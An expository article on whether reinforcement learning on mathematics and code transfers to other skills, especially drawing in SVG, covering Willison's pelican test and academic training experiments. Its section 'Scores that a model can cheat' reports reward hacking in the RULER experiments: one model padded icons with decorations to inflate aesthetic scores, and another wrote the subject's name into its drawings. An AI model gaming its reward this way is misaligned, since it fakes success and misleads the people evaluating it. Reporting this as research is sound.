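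Chu and colleagues tested whether a model can still do a task when its rules or appearance change. In their card game, the model has to combine four cards to make 24, using each once. During training, jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10. In the test, they counted as 11, 12 and 13. Under the training rule, a queen, a 6, a 4 and a 2 can make 24 as 10 + 6 + 4 × 2. Under the new rule, the same combination gives 26, so the model has to find another, such as 12 + 6 + 4 + 2.

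In the second task, the model followed directions through city streets. It chose compass directions such as "north" in training and relative ones such as "left" in the test. Both tasks had a text version and a version with images. Chu and colleagues used PPO rather than GRPO. They started reinforcement and imitation from the same point and gave each the same amount of computation.

| Change between training and test | Before | After imitation | After reinforcement |
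|---|---|---|---|
| New card values, text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| New card values, images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| New direction words, text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| New direction words, images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |
| Red cards after training on black | 23.6% | 13.7% | 41.2% |
| Other cities after training on New York | 16.7% | 11.1% | 77.8% |

Reinforcement helped and imitation hurt in every case. The gains from reinforcement were much larger on new appearances than on new card values, where the model still failed about 85% of the time. Reinforcement also made the model better at recognising the cards, partly because the reward in the image version penalised misreading them.

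This is encouraging for visual tasks, but the new images of cards and streets were similar to those the model had trained on. The experiment shows that training on some images can help with similar ones, which is a much weaker claim than that training on mathematics improves a model's vision.

### Conversation as a comparison

If a model programs better after training on mathematics, other training might have had the same effect. *Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tests this by training copies of Qwen3-4B-Base with the same method on different tasks, using 5,000 prompts each. One copy practised competition mathematics, with an automatic check of the final answer. Another practised open-ended conversation and had its replies scored by a reward model, a separate network trained on human preferences to judge replies. This reward model had no correct answers to compare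 the replies with.

| Training | MATH500 (mathematics) | HumanEval (programming) | GPQA (science) | AlpacaEval 2 (conversation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 58.5 | 43.4 | 4.3 |
| Mathematics, automatic check | 79.8 | 82.9 | 43.4 | 29.9 |
| Conversation, reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 49.0 | 61.2 |

Mathematics practice raised the programming score by 24 points, even though the problems included almost no programming. But conversation practice raised it by the same amount, and improved mathematics nearly as much as mathematics practice did. Most of the benefit therefore can't come from anything specific to mathematics. It may come from a habit that both kinds of practice encourage, such as working through a request carefully and finishing the answer.

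Conversation is an imperfect control because the prompts cover many subjects and, as Yin and colleagues suggest, a good reward model may itself detect correct reasoning. Training on mathematics also led to slightly higher scores on the hardest competition problems, with 14.3% on AIME against 11.7% for training on conversation.

Transfer in the other direction, from checkable problems to conversation, was incomplete. Training on mathematics raised conversation scores to only about half the level that training on conversation achieved. *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains* (2025) cites a more hopeful example, DeepSeek-R1, which writes fiction and other creative work very well although most of its reinforcement learning was on reasoning. But DeepSeek did not train it on reasoning alone, so its writing is weaker evidence than the controlled comparison.

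The science results conflict with those of Huan and colleagues, whose model gained 15 points on GPQA. That study used a larger model and more problems, which may explain the difference. Chance also plays a part. This version of GPQA has only 198 questions, so a score near 43% has a standard error of about 3.5 points. The 24-point gain in programming is far too large to be this kind of noise.

### Mathematics helping code, and code helping mathematics

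Skills do not carry over equally in both directions. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) trained models on mathematics, code, general reasoning or SQL, a language for querying databases, and tested each model on the other subjects. Training on mathematics helped most and improved results in all three other subjects. Training on the other subjects improved mathematics only slightly or made it worse, and SQL helped least. These results are mathematical bounds on accuracy rather than ordinary test scores, so the sizes of the gains are hard to compare with those in other studies.

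DeepSeek had tested the effect of code on mathematics earlier in development, before any reinforcement learning. It trained one copy of a small model on 400 billion tokens of code and another on 400 billion tokens of general text, then trained both on 150 billion tokens of mathematics. The copy that began with code solved 21.9% of a set of school-level word problems, compared with 19.1% for the other.

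The mathematics stage lowered the first copy's score on MBPP, a test of simple Python programs, from 40.0% to 17.0%. When DeepSeek mixed code and mathematics from the start, the model scored 39.4% on MBPP but did worse on word problems without Python, at 17.6%. DeepSeek suspected that a model with only 1.3 billion weights was too small to absorb both. In Yin and colleagues' experiment, however, reinforcement learning on mathematics raised the MBPP score from 44.1% to 61.1%. Whether mathematics helps or harms programming thus depends on how the model learns it.

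### From text to images

*VOLD* (2025) reports that training on text alone can make a model better at reasoning about visual problems, an effect that neither previous experiment tested. The researchers combined GRPO with distillation, in which a student model learns from the output probabilities of a stronger teacher. The teacher handled only text, while the student could also take images. The method worked only after the researchers had brought the student's way of answering closer to the teacher's.

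The student could already process images, so it only had to learn to reason about what it extracted from them. Extracting the information can be harder than reasoning about it. *MIRROR* (2026) found that models perform differently on text and image versions of the same problem. It used the version a model handled better to teach it the other, which would be unnecessary if the skill carried over fully on its own. Ng suspects that part of the trouble is the way models convert images into tokens, which he says "still seems like a hack".

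Higher scores on visual mathematics do not always mean that a model sees better. *MathSight* (2025) presented university-level problems with an original diagram, a hand-drawn copy, a photograph or no image. Strong models often did as well or better without the image. On problems like these, a model could improve through better algebra while its vision stayed the same. Drawing in SVG is a stricter test of vision, because algebra alone will not reveal that a wheel is in the wrong place.

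### Small models and short distances

The models in the main experiments had between 1.3 and 14 billion weights and were far weaker than the leading systems of late 2026. Larger models may learn more connections between subjects, or they may have less left to gain because their developers have already trained them on everything in these tests. Huan and colleagues and Yin and colleagues both relied on Qwen3 models for their main results, so their findings may also depend on what Alibaba included in Qwen3's pretraining data.

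The transfer distances are also short. In Barnett and Ceci's terms, moving from competition mathematics to programming changes the field of knowledge but not the modality, since the model still reads a short question and writes an answer. The street navigation task is the closest to robotics, but it needs no real-time control, because the scene stays the same while the model picks a word such as "left" from a list. Even over these short distances, gains from training on mathematics ranged from 24 points in programming to fewer than 3 in medicine.

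### Does reinforcement only bring out what pretraining put in?

A common objection to all these results is that the models may have already learned to program in pretraining, and reinforcement only led them to use that knowledge more reliably. The success of conversation practice supports this objection. Most of the gains in mathematics and code also appeared within 1,000 prompts, which is very few for learning a new subject. General-Reasoner-4B, which other researchers trained on 46 times as many prompts, scored 85.4% in programming, only slightly higher than the 82.9% scored by the copy that practised mathematics. The objection also fits the design of GRPO, which can reinforce only what the model already produces.

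One way to test the objection is to give the untrained model more attempts. If reinforcement only makes existing solutions more frequent, the untrained model should catch up, since a model that solves a problem 10% of the time has a 97% chance of solving it at least once in 32 tries. Yin and colleagues ran this test on 90 AIME problems, and the trained models stayed ahead at every number of attempts up to 32. Mathematics practice also reduced reasoning errors on MATH500 from 26.6% to 19.6%. Format errors had been only 1.8% before practice, so the improvement was not just in format. This is good evidence against the strongest version of the objection, though the untrained model might still catch up after several hundred attempts.

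Making existing skills more reliable can also give a model new abilities. Suppose a solution needs three unusual steps, and the model takes each with a probability of 1%. It will find the whole solution about once in a million attempts, so it would learn almost nothing from practicing on that problem directly. If practice on easier problems raises each probability to 50%, the model will succeed about once in eight attempts.

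If reinforcement learning mainly brings out and combines what a model already has, its effect on drawing and robotics depends on what pretraining contains. The web has plenty of SVG files and written advice on how to pick up a cup, so training on mathematics could plausibly improve drawings or a robot's plans. But the web has very few records of the joint movements that pick up the cup, so more mathematics would do little for direct motor control.

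## The pelican on a bicycle: an informal test of drawing in code

The best-known test of whether language models can draw in code began as a joke. In October 2024 Simon Willison, a software developer who blogs about language models, asked 16 of them to "Generate an SVG of a pelican riding a bicycle". He chose the subject because he likes pelicans and was fairly sure that no SVG file of one on a bicycle existed for the models to have seen in training (Willison, 2024, *Pelicans on a bicycle*). A model would therefore have to combine what it had learned about pelicans, bicycles and SVG.

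Willison has since given the same prompt to nearly every major new model. He usually generates one drawing per setting and judges it himself, so any single result is weak evidence. But the collection covers two years and most of the large AI companies, and the mistakes are easy to describe.

### Drawing without looking

A model writes an SVG file as text, from the first token to the last, and normally gets no image of the result. Take the two wheels from the earlier example, both with a radius of 20, the back one centred at (30, 70) and the front one at (75, 70). The fork is the tube that holds the front wheel. It has to run from the handlebars, say at (68, 40), to the hub at the wheel's centre:

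`<line x1="68" y1="40" x2="75" y2="70" stroke="black" />`

If the model writes `y2="60"` instead, the tube stops ten units above the hub, halfway to the rim, and the wheel isn't attached to the frame. A similar slip in a program would often make it crash or fail a test, but here only somebody looking at the picture would notice.

The numbers also depend on one another. If the model moves the front wheel five units to the right to make room for the pelican's feet, it has to move the end of the fork and every spoke as well. The order of the shapes matters too, because later shapes in an SVG file cover earlier ones. To put one leg on each side of the bicycle, the model has to write the far leg first, then the frame, then the near leg. If it writes the whole bicycle and then the whole bird, both legs will be in front of the frame.

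Models that reason before answering can catch some of these errors by calculation. Willison's ongoing series of posts, *pelican-riding-a-bicycle* (2026), quotes summaries of this reasoning. Claude Fable 5.1 calculated that a beak starting at (484, 84) would overlap the pelican's helmet, so it shrank the helmet. It also moved one control point to the right because the point was bending the fork backwards.

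A harness can make the task easier by letting the model see its drawing and revise it, which Willison's standard test does not do. Glaser's *Agentic Pelican on a Bicycle* describes a run in which Gemini 3 Pro converted each version of its drawing to an image, inspected a screenshot and revised the file, producing at least seven versions. The second version improved the bicycle frame and the shape of the bird, but the sixth added motion lines that were partly wrong.

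### Drawings from 2024 to November 2026

In the first batch, Claude 3.5 Sonnet drew the bicycle as two circles joined by a triangle. Its pelican was a grey oval with a circle for a head, a banana-shaped beak, and two legs dangling from the bottom. A year later, Willison still called the best models' attempts "laughably awful" in *What happens if AI labs train for pelicans riding bicycles?* (2025). Few models could get the shape of the bicycle frame right. His favourite, by GPT-5, had a correct frame, spokes, and legs that reached the pedals.

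The drawings improved quickly in 2026. In February, Willison (2026), in *Gemini 3 Deep Think*, thought that Google's model had drawn the best pelican so far. In August, Qwen 3.8 27B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba that fits in a 17-gigabyte file, drew a correct frame, a wing touching the handlebars and a leg on each side of the bicycle, which Willison called "very rare". The drawing took 21 minutes on his own hardware. In September, GPT-6 Astra drew much better pelicans than GPT-5.6, but it reliably separated the legs only at its highest reasoning setting.

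By November the best drawings had few obvious faults. Willison (2026) found that GPT-6.2 Astra drew a good bicycle and a pelican with its feet on the correct sides of the frame, one wing on the handlebars, and a hooked bill with a proper pouch. Gemini 4 Carbon added a sailor hat and a basket with a fish in it. Quality still varied between companies. GLM-5.4, from the Chinese lab Z.ai, drew a recognisable pelican, but the bicycle did not look as if it could be steered.

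Some of the strongest models drew nothing at their maximum reasoning setting. Claude Opus 5.5 used up its limit of 128,000 tokens while still planning the picture. Willison tried again and got the same result, and each failure cost $2.56 and took nearly 20 minutes. The reasoning had reached details such as the length of the pelican's shin and the teeth on the chainring. Claude Sonnet 5.5 failed in the same way, and so did Claude Fable 5.2 in November, although the two previous Fable models had finished their drawings at that setting. The three models that failed all drew good pelicans with less reasoning, so they were able to draw but didn't stop planning in time.

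### Did labs train on the famous prompt?

The pelican is now a familiar task. Claude Haiku 5.5 began its reasoning by calling the prompt "the classic pelican-on-bicycle SVG test", and Willison worries that two years of his posts have biased models towards drawing pelicans. A company could also train on the prompt deliberately. Willison has long argued that it would get caught, because he would test any excellent model on other creatures and vehicles, and those drawings would be much worse. He had only spot-checked this.

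In July 2026, Dylan Castillo's *Are AI labs pelicanmaxxing?* made the check systematic with 48 prompts, pairing each of eight animals (pelican, flamingo, heron, otter, raccoon, antelope, whale and cat) with each of six vehicles (bicycle, unicycle, skateboard, scooter, plane and boat). Seven models from different labs each drew every combination three times, for a total of 1,008 drawings. The models rarely produced invalid code, and the whole experiment needed only 11 retries. Another model, GPT-5.6 Luna, rated each drawing from 1 to 5 for the animal, the vehicle and the coherence of the action, and the drawing's score was the average of the three ratings.

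The scores show no sign that the labs trained on the famous prompt, since that should have made pelicans, bicycles or the combination score unusually well. Pelicans came sixth of the eight animals, below herons and above flamingos, the two most similar birds. Bicycles came fifth of the six vehicles, and the pelican on a bicycle came 42nd of the 48 combinations.

A low rank could mean that the subject is hard. The judge found a missing or disconnected part in two-thirds of the bicycles, so a lab might train on bicycles and still draw them worse than skateboards. Castillo therefore fitted a regression that uses all seven labs' drawings to estimate the difficulty of each combination and each lab's general level. Suppose pelicans on bicycles average 3.0 across the labs. The regression predicts 3.4 for a lab that usually scores 0.4 above the others and has no particular strength in pelicans or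 bicycles. If that lab scores 3.9, the remaining 0.5 is its boost on the famous combination.

No lab had a statistically significant boost on the pelican riding a bicycle. The largest was 0.35 points for GLM-5.2, with a p-value of 0.12, which means that chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 12% of the time. The boosts for pelicans on any vehicle were all between −0.11 and +0.14. Of the 21 estimates, only a boost of 0.27 for Gemini 3.5 Flash on bicycles passed the usual threshold of 0.05 (p = 0.022). But chance alone would produce about one such result in 21 tests, and this one misses the threshold of about 0.002 set by a standard correction for multiple tests.

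Castillo also looked for signs of a memorised picture. All 21 pelicans on bicycles faced right, which happened with no other combination. This is weak evidence of memorisation, because 81% of all bicycle drawings and 78% of all pelican drawings also faced right. If each pelican on a bicycle had a 90% chance of facing right, all 21 would do so about 11% of the time, so one unanimous result among 48 combinations is unsurprising. Recurring details were no stronger as evidence, since they also appeared in other combinations, such as the sun in every drawing of a flamingo on a boat.

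### What the experiment could not detect

The estimates have 95% confidence intervals of about ±0.6 points on average, so a real boost of half a point, like the one in the invented example, could easily have gone unnoticed. The experiment cost about $80, which paid for only three drawings of each combination per lab.

Castillo did not check whether the judge would give the same scores twice. A bias toward one lab's style would do little harm, because it would raise that lab's scores on all 48 combinations. Random errors would widen the intervals, and the results would be meaningless if the judge could not tell good drawings from bad.

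The regression also compares each lab with the average of all seven. If every lab had trained equally hard on the famous prompt, the regression would attribute the shared improvement to the combination being easy and show no boost for any lab. The rank of 42nd makes this less likely, but doesn't rule it out for a difficult subject.

The most important limitation for the question of transfer is that the experiment cannot detect whether a lab trained on SVG as a whole, which Castillo considers the more plausible story. Such training would raise scores on every combination, just as a general improvement in the model would. The results do show that skill at drawing one subject in SVG spreads to others. Few labs can have trained on whales riding unicycles, yet models from all seven labs drew whales better than pelicans. This is near transfer, within SVG, and it provides little evidence about whether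 programming or mathematics helped.

### Evidence of training on vector graphics

Google is the clearest case of a lab investing in SVG. In October 2026 Willison wrote that it was the only lab he knew of whose staff had invested specifically in SVG, and Castillo says it does so openly. When Gemini 3.1 Pro came out in February, Jeff Dean, who leads Google's work on Gemini, posted a video that reminded Willison of his plan to test other creatures on other vehicles. Willison later suggested that Google might have optimised its models for any animal on any vehicle. Gemini's drawings have been consistently good, as one would expect from direct training.

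The evidence about OpenAI is harder to interpret. In November 2025 its employee Aidan McLaughlin denied training for the test, writing "we do not hill climb on svg art". If that was still true when GPT-6 Astra appeared ten months later, the large improvement in its drawings would be good evidence of transfer. But the policy may have changed, and OpenAI's video introducing Astra to developers promoted its skill at building 3D models, including animals. Training on 3D models would probably help with flat drawings too.

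A comparison from April 2026 suggests that programming skill is not enough to draw well in code. Willison tried two models released on the same day. The Qwen model, a 20.9-gigabyte file running on a laptop, drew a correct bicycle frame. Claude Opus 4.7 got the frame wrong, and made a different mistake when Willison set its reasoning to the maximum. He suspected that Alibaba might have trained Qwen on pelicans, so he tried a prompt he had kept in reserve, a flamingo riding a unicycle, and again preferred Qwen's drawing.

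Opus 4.7 rebuilt a bioinformatics toolkit in the MirrorCode benchmark, and Willison very much doubted that the small Qwen model was more powerful or useful. If drawing in SVG depended mainly on programming ability, Opus should have won easily. Most likely, Alibaba's training included more or better vector graphics, though Willison had only a few drawings and judged them by his own taste. The comparison is evidence against the text-and-code hypothesis, at least in its strong form, in which models need no practice at drawing itself.

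Z.ai's models provide similar evidence. GLM-5.1 and GLM-5.2 drew in a distinctive style, and Willison thought GLM-5.2's pelicans outclassed those of GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5, although he did not consider GLM-5.2 as capable a model as Fable. With GLM-5.3, the style suddenly became much more like that of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. This sudden change seems more likely to come from a change in training data than from a gradual gain in ability. GLM-5.4, which Z.ai presented as a step towards more general coding, drew about as well as GLM-5.3.

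### Evidence of general ability

Models from many companies have improved. Willison described the pelican from Mistral Large 3, released in December 2025, as terrible, while Mistral Large 4 drew a good one in October 2026. In a year, Anthropic's small Haiku model went from drawing a round tan bird to drawing a good pelican on a well-formed bicycle, and Meta's models improved with each monthly release. All these companies may have trained on SVG, but an increase in general ability is a simpler explanation for so many of them improving at once. More SVG in everyone's pretraining data, including pelicans drawn by earlier models, would also produce broad improvement.

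Reasoning provides better evidence because it can be varied while the model's weights stay the same. Qwen 3.8 27B produced its good August drawing after about 22,000 tokens of reasoning. With reasoning switched off, it drew a badly shaped frame and a pelican whose feet missed the pedals and whose wings weren't reaching for the handlebars. At its default reasoning setting, the smaller of DeepSeek's V4 models drew a bicycle with disconnected frame tubes and handlebars. At a higher setting, it drew the pelican gripping the handlebars with a foot on the pedal.

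Extra training on SVG cannot explain the difference between two drawings by the same model. Developers train reasoning largely on mathematics and code, and if the general-ability hypothesis is right, skills such as checking one's own calculations should spread to other tasks. But a lab could have rewarded good drawings during reinforcement learning, which would have taught the model to reason about drawings in particular.

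More reasoning doesn't always help, either. Meta's Muse Ember did not consistently draw better at higher reasoning settings, and at one setting it failed to return a complete file. GPT-6 Astra at its lowest setting drew a better pelican than GPT-5.6 Sol did at any setting, and the drawing cost under 10 cents. Whatever changed between those two models mattered more than the amount of reasoning.

Unusual prompts test whether the skill extends beyond familiar scenes. In April, Willison (2026) asked a Qwen model to draw a North Virginia opossum on an e-scooter. It produced an elaborate neon scene, but the animal looked like a cat and the scooter like a motorcycle. The model had learned to make attractive pictures more reliably than it had learned to draw what he asked for.

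### Do more capable models draw better?

For the first year and a half, Willison found that better pelicans generally came from more useful models. In April 2026 he wrote that the Qwen result had broken this connection, and by July he was advising people not to compare models by their pelicans. His later posts also quote scores from the Intelligence Index, which Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, compiles from many benchmarks. The table lists some of these scores beside his descriptions of the drawings.

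| Model | Index | Drawing |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 3 | 9 | Terrible |
| Muse Ember | 36 | Acceptable frame, fish in the basket, odd blue hat |
| Mistral Large 4 | 38 | Good pouch, feet on pedals, but both pedals in front of the frame |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 54 | Plainest of the three Gemini 4 models |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 55 | Good frame, feet on pedals, but both legs on one side |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 60 | Best of the three Gemini 4 models |
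| Gemini 4 Neon | 61 | Better than Hydrogen, worse than Carbon |

Across the whole range of index scores, more capable models draw better, but the index is a poor predictor among models with similar scores. Carbon, for example, beats Neon despite scoring a point lower. This pattern would make sense if general ability and practice with SVG both matter, since differences in SVG training can outweigh a small gap in ability but not a large one. The overall trend is only weak evidence that general ability causes better drawing, because newer models have usually had more training of every kind, probably including more SVG.

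The rankings also depend on which model judges the drawings. For his 2025 talk *2025 in LLMs so far, illustrated by Pelicans on Bicycles*, Willison had a model choose the better drawing in each pair and turned the results into Elo ratings, the system used for chess players. Votes from many people would be better evidence, and the website Arena collects them for a similar task, in which models write web pages as code. In July 2026, Kimi K3 led that ranking ahead of Claude Fable 5. Yet on benchmarks published by K3's developer, Moonshot, it was behind both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. So among the top models, people's preferences when judging code by its appearance did not match general ability, as Willison had also found with pelicans.

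## Training models to draw with feedback from the rendered image

Outsiders can only guess how much commercial labs train their models on vector graphics, but several academic groups have done this training openly, using open-weight models. Their experiments measure how much a model's drawing improves after some training, and so how much of its weakness came from a lack of it.

### The training loop

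The method adds a rendering step to the reinforcement learning that developers use for mathematics. The model writes several SVG files for the same instruction. A renderer turns each file into an image, and an automatic scorer rates the images. GRPO, or a close variant, then uses the scores to update the model.

Suppose a model draws a bicycle eight times, and the fork reaches the hub in one drawing but stops short in the other seven. If the drawings are otherwise equally good, that one scores slightly higher, and training makes its coordinates more likely. Nobody has to work out which coordinate was wrong in the others, but the model needs many attempts to learn which tokens made the difference, as it does in mathematics.

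Rendering takes almost no time. *Render-in-the-Loop* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) timed a model that renders its picture after every shape. An average drawing took 43 seconds, of which rendering took 0.04 seconds. Drawing therefore meets most of Wei's conditions for a trainable task, but it still needs a score that tracks quality.

### Copying a picture

The score is easiest to define when the model has to reproduce a given image, because the program can compare the two pictures directly. Liu, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *RefineSVG*, use this reward:

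`reward = 0.3 × exp(−3 × pixel error) + 0.5 × feature similarity + 0.2 × brevity`

Pixel error is the mean squared difference between the two images' pixels. Feature similarity measures how alike the images' contents are, according to DINOv2, an image-recognition network. Brevity is 1 for code up to 1.5 times as long as the original file and falls to 0 at three times the length. A short file with a pixel error of 0.06 and a feature similarity of 0.92 scores 0.25 for pixel error, 0.46 for feature similarity and 0.20 for brevity, a total of 0.91. A file that does not render scores −0.5.

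Pixel error alone would be a poor guide because it can rate a blank page above a nearly correct drawing. If the target is a thin black line on white and the model draws the same line slightly too far to the left, the pixels are wrong both where the line should be and where the model drew it. A blank page is wrong only where the line should be, so it has half the error. Feature similarity corrects for this because the network produces similar features for a line and a slightly shifted copy of it.

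Liu and colleagues first trained a model with 7 billion weights to imitate 1.52 million SVG files, which hardly helped. Feature similarity rose from 0.73 to 0.77, but pixel error worsened from 0.35 to 0.41, and the average file grew to about 8,900 tokens. Reinforcement learning with the reward then raised similarity to 0.88 and cut pixel error to 0.07. In the full method, the model also learns to correct a first draft after seeing it rendered, which brought similarity to 0.92 and pixel error to 0.06.

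GPT-5.2, a far larger commercial model, matched the small model on feature similarity but had twice the pixel error. However, the small model was trained to improve exactly these two measures. On a third measure of similarity, which was not in the reward, GPT-5.2 still scored higher, at 0.95 to 0.93.

### VectorGym

*VectorGym* (Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests models on four tasks: turning a rough sketch into clean SVG, editing an existing file, drawing from a description, and describing a picture from its code. The files come from GitHub, with about 6,500 for training and 300 for testing. More than 20 annotators made the sketches, descriptions and edits, and were told to avoid trivial edits such as changing a colour. One edit turns a pie chart into a bar chart.

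An AI judge scores each result from 0 to 5. To choose the judge, Rodriguez and colleagues collected about 674 ratings from 17 engineers and design experts and compared seven models' scores with those ratings. They picked GPT-5.1 for edits and Gemini 3 Pro for everything else. The average correlations with human ratings were 0.81 for sketches, 0.70 for captions, 0.70 for edits and only 0.40 for drawings from text.

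These averages include the annotators' own reference work, which mostly gets high marks, so there is little variation to correlate. For the models' output alone, the averages are about 0.75, 0.60, 0.60 and 0.55. That is good enough to compare models over hundreds of drawings, but the mark for any single drawing is unreliable.

The table shows the judge's marks, rescaled to be out of 100. The overall score combines these marks with automatic measures of similarity to the reference image or text.

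| Model | Sketch | Edit | Text to SVG | Caption | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 33.0 | 57.4 | 55.2 | 25.2 | 58.74 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B after training | 46.0 | 67.0 | 72.8 | 35.8 | 66.05 |
| Qwen3-VL 235B | 40.0 | 60.4 | 66.8 | 40.4 | 62.32 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 58.8 | 79.4 | 89.0 | 59.2 | 70.31 |
| GPT-5.1 | 64.0 | 78.0 | 93.0 | 62.2 | 71.36 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2 | 81.2 | 89.8 | 70.4 | 73.17 |

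Gemini 3 Pro came first on a benchmark for which it also did most of the judging. Bias towards its own output probably does not explain this, since the human raters also preferred its sketches and captions to those of the two other models they rated. All the commercial models in the table date from 2025, and their successors may well score higher.

Rodriguez and colleagues trained the model with 8 billion weights on all four tasks at once. They rewarded drawings for similarity to the reference image and captions for similarity in meaning to the reference text. The model made about 800,000 attempts in two days on a single machine with eight graphics processors. Its overall score on the benchmark rose by 7.3 points, passing that of the 235-billion-weight model from the same family. The gain was about twice the 3.6-point lead that the larger model, with about 29 times as many weights, had held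 before the training.

The overall score favours the small trained model because it includes measures close to the training reward. The small model still beats the large one on all three drawing tasks by the judge's marks, which were not part of the reward, but it loses on captions. Its captions match the reference texts more closely than those of any commercial model, so training improved this match more than it improved the captions' quality.

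### Scores that a model can cheat

Reward hacking, in which a model learns to raise its score in ways its designers did not want, is the extreme form of this problem. It is a particular danger when the model draws from a description, because a prompt such as "a pelican riding a bicycle" has many good answers and no single image to compare them with. VectorGym still uses a reference image, so it penalises a good drawing if its pelican faces the opposite way from the one in the reference.

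An alternative is to use general-purpose image scores. For example, the CLIP network measures how well an image matches a text, and other networks give an aesthetic score, which predicts how attractive people will find an image. Ran, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *RULER*, point out that developers calibrated these scores on photographs and similar images. Across 900 SVG drawings, they found that the rank correlation with human ratings of quality was 0.55 for CLIP and 0.61 for an aesthetic score.

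Ran and colleagues then trained Qwen3-8B, a text-only model, to maximise a combination of CLIP and two scores of attractiveness. On icons, the aesthetic score rose from 4.4 to 6.2. But the model had learned to cover its icons with overlapping strokes and repeated decorations, and the average file grew from about 300 tokens to 6,300. A separate measure of quality fell from 0.395 to 0.262, so the model drew icons worse than it had before training.

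### A rubric for each instruction

RULER scores each drawing against six criteria that a strong model, Claude Opus 4.6, writes for that particular instruction. The criteria cover whether the subject is recognisable, whether its important parts are present, the quality of the shapes, the composition, the finish and the style. Composition has a weight of 4 and the others 5 each, for a total of 29. A smaller model that can process images then scores the rendered drawing from 0 to 1 on each criterion.

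Suppose a drawing of a pelican on a bicycle scores 0.8, 0.6, 0.5, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.5, with a low mark for finish because a wheel is detached. The weighted average is 17.6 / 29 = 0.61. If another attempt has the wheel attached and earns 0.8 for finish, its average is 0.68. A judge asked only whether the picture shows a pelican on a bicycle might give both drawings the same mark, and then the model would learn nothing from the difference.

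The rubrics for about 30,700 training instructions cost $2,013 to produce. To test the results, Ran and colleagues used a different judge, GPT-5-mini, with one general rubric for all drawings. Its scores had a rank correlation of 0.79 with people's ratings of the 900 drawings, much higher than those of CLIP or the aesthetic score. The table gives the results on illustrations and icons.

| Training reward for Qwen3-8B | Illustrations | Icons |
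|---|---|---|
| None | 0.432 | 0.395 |
| CLIP and two attractiveness scores | 0.464 | 0.262 |
| One rubric for all instructions | 0.660 | 0.591 |
| A rubric for each instruction (RULER) | 0.693 | 0.683 |

Most of the improvement came from using a rubric at all. Tailoring the rubric to the instruction added 0.03 on illustrations and 0.09 on icons. The trained model drew about as well as the much larger DeepSeek-V3, which scored 0.686 and 0.673.

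The icon results are less reliable than the table suggests. In five further runs, RULER averaged 0.662 on icons and the untrained Qwen3-32B averaged 0.566. Qwen3-32B had scored 0.681 in the original single run, and the difference is too large to be ordinary variation between runs. Small leads over other models therefore mean little.

RULER clearly improved on the original model. In blind comparisons, people preferred its drawing to the untrained model's in 122 of 150 cases and preferred the untrained model's in 14. They also preferred RULER's drawings to Qwen3-32B's, by 84 to 43. Against VectorFusion, an older method that adjusts each picture for over an hour, the result was nearly even, at 73 to 64.

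Rubrics can fail too. Ran and colleagues tried a stricter rubric that focused on structure and dropped the style criteria. The model began writing the object's name inside the picture, which made the subject easy to identify without a good drawing. It did this even though the rubric subtracted points for text, and the model scored only 0.536 on illustrations.

### Can a model use the sight of its own drawing?

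In RULER, the model's only feedback from the image is a single number, given after the drawing is finished. The model never receives an image as input. People look at the page as they draw, and a model that can process images could in principle do the same.

Liang and colleagues tested whether existing models can use feedback from the rendered image without special training. They had GPT-5 and a Qwen model draw in steps and showed them the unfinished picture after each step. The feedback didn't consistently improve the drawings and often made them worse. When GPT-5 copied illustrations, for example, a standard measure of visual difference from the target rose from 0.345 without feedback to 0.388 with it.

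Both models could interpret images and write SVG, the two skills that the task seems to need, but they had probably had little practice at choosing the next shape by looking at an incomplete picture. Liang and colleagues gave a Qwen model with 8 billion weights that practice by splitting 850,000 drawings into steps and inserting the rendered canvas after each one. On illustrations drawn from text, the statistical distance between its images and real ones was 137.9, compared with 155.8 after ordinary fine-tuning on finished files. Its images took 1.5 times as long to generate.

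The trained model still failed in characteristic ways. It drew a normal clock when asked for a melting one, and in another picture it drew a rainbow but left out the house. It can only add shapes, not delete them, so it has to cover an early mistake with more shapes.

Gemini 3 Pro did benefit somewhat from seeing its work in Glaser's pelican experiment, perhaps because it didn't have this restriction. It saw complete drafts and could rewrite anything in them. It may also have benefited because revising a complete draft is easier than continuing a half-finished one, or because Gemini 3 Pro is a newer model than GPT-5.

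Training also helps models revise their drawings. Before reinforcement learning, Liu and colleagues trained their model on 20,000 examples of flawed drafts and corrected versions. Without this step, feature similarity was 0.89 instead of 0.92, and in a smaller model it was 0.79 instead of 0.89. *IntroSVG* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trains a single model to draw, criticise the rendered result and revise the code. The model learns to criticise from about 50,000 assessments by GPT-4o.

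### Tasks that remain difficult

Early tests found that models made more mistakes about visual details when files were complicated. In *SVGenius*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2025) asked 22 models multiple-choice questions about SVG code without showing them the picture. On questions about visible properties, such as colours and the number of shapes, GPT-4o scored 83% for simple drawings but only 42% for complex ones, compared with 25% for guessing. On questions about what the drawing meant or was for, its score fell only from 68% to 64%. Changing a drawing's style while preserving its content was the hardest task.

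Models' understanding has improved since then. In *Graphic-Design-Bench*, Deganutti, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) asked models from early 2026 similar questions about a different set of drawings. The best scores were 87% on questions about visible properties and 94% on questions about meaning. The benchmark covers about 50 professional design tasks. Deganutti and colleagues call a task unsolved if the best model scores below 80%, a threshold they set with design experts.

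In editing tasks, models repair most broken files, but they make mistakes such as wrong angles and displaced shapes when an instruction combines several geometric changes, like rotating and resizing. In SVG, doubling the size of a drawing also doubles its distance from the top left corner. On a 100-by-100 canvas, a wheel centred at (50, 50) moves to the bottom right corner unless the model also moves it back. The models were also poor at shortening code without changing the picture. At best, they cut it to 87% of its original length, while a free conventional program cut it to 63%.

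GPT-5.4 copies pictures well, with a structural similarity of 0.918 to the target, where 1 is a perfect match. It scored lower on charts (0.833) and lowest when drawing from a description (0.733), a task Deganutti and colleagues call unsolved.

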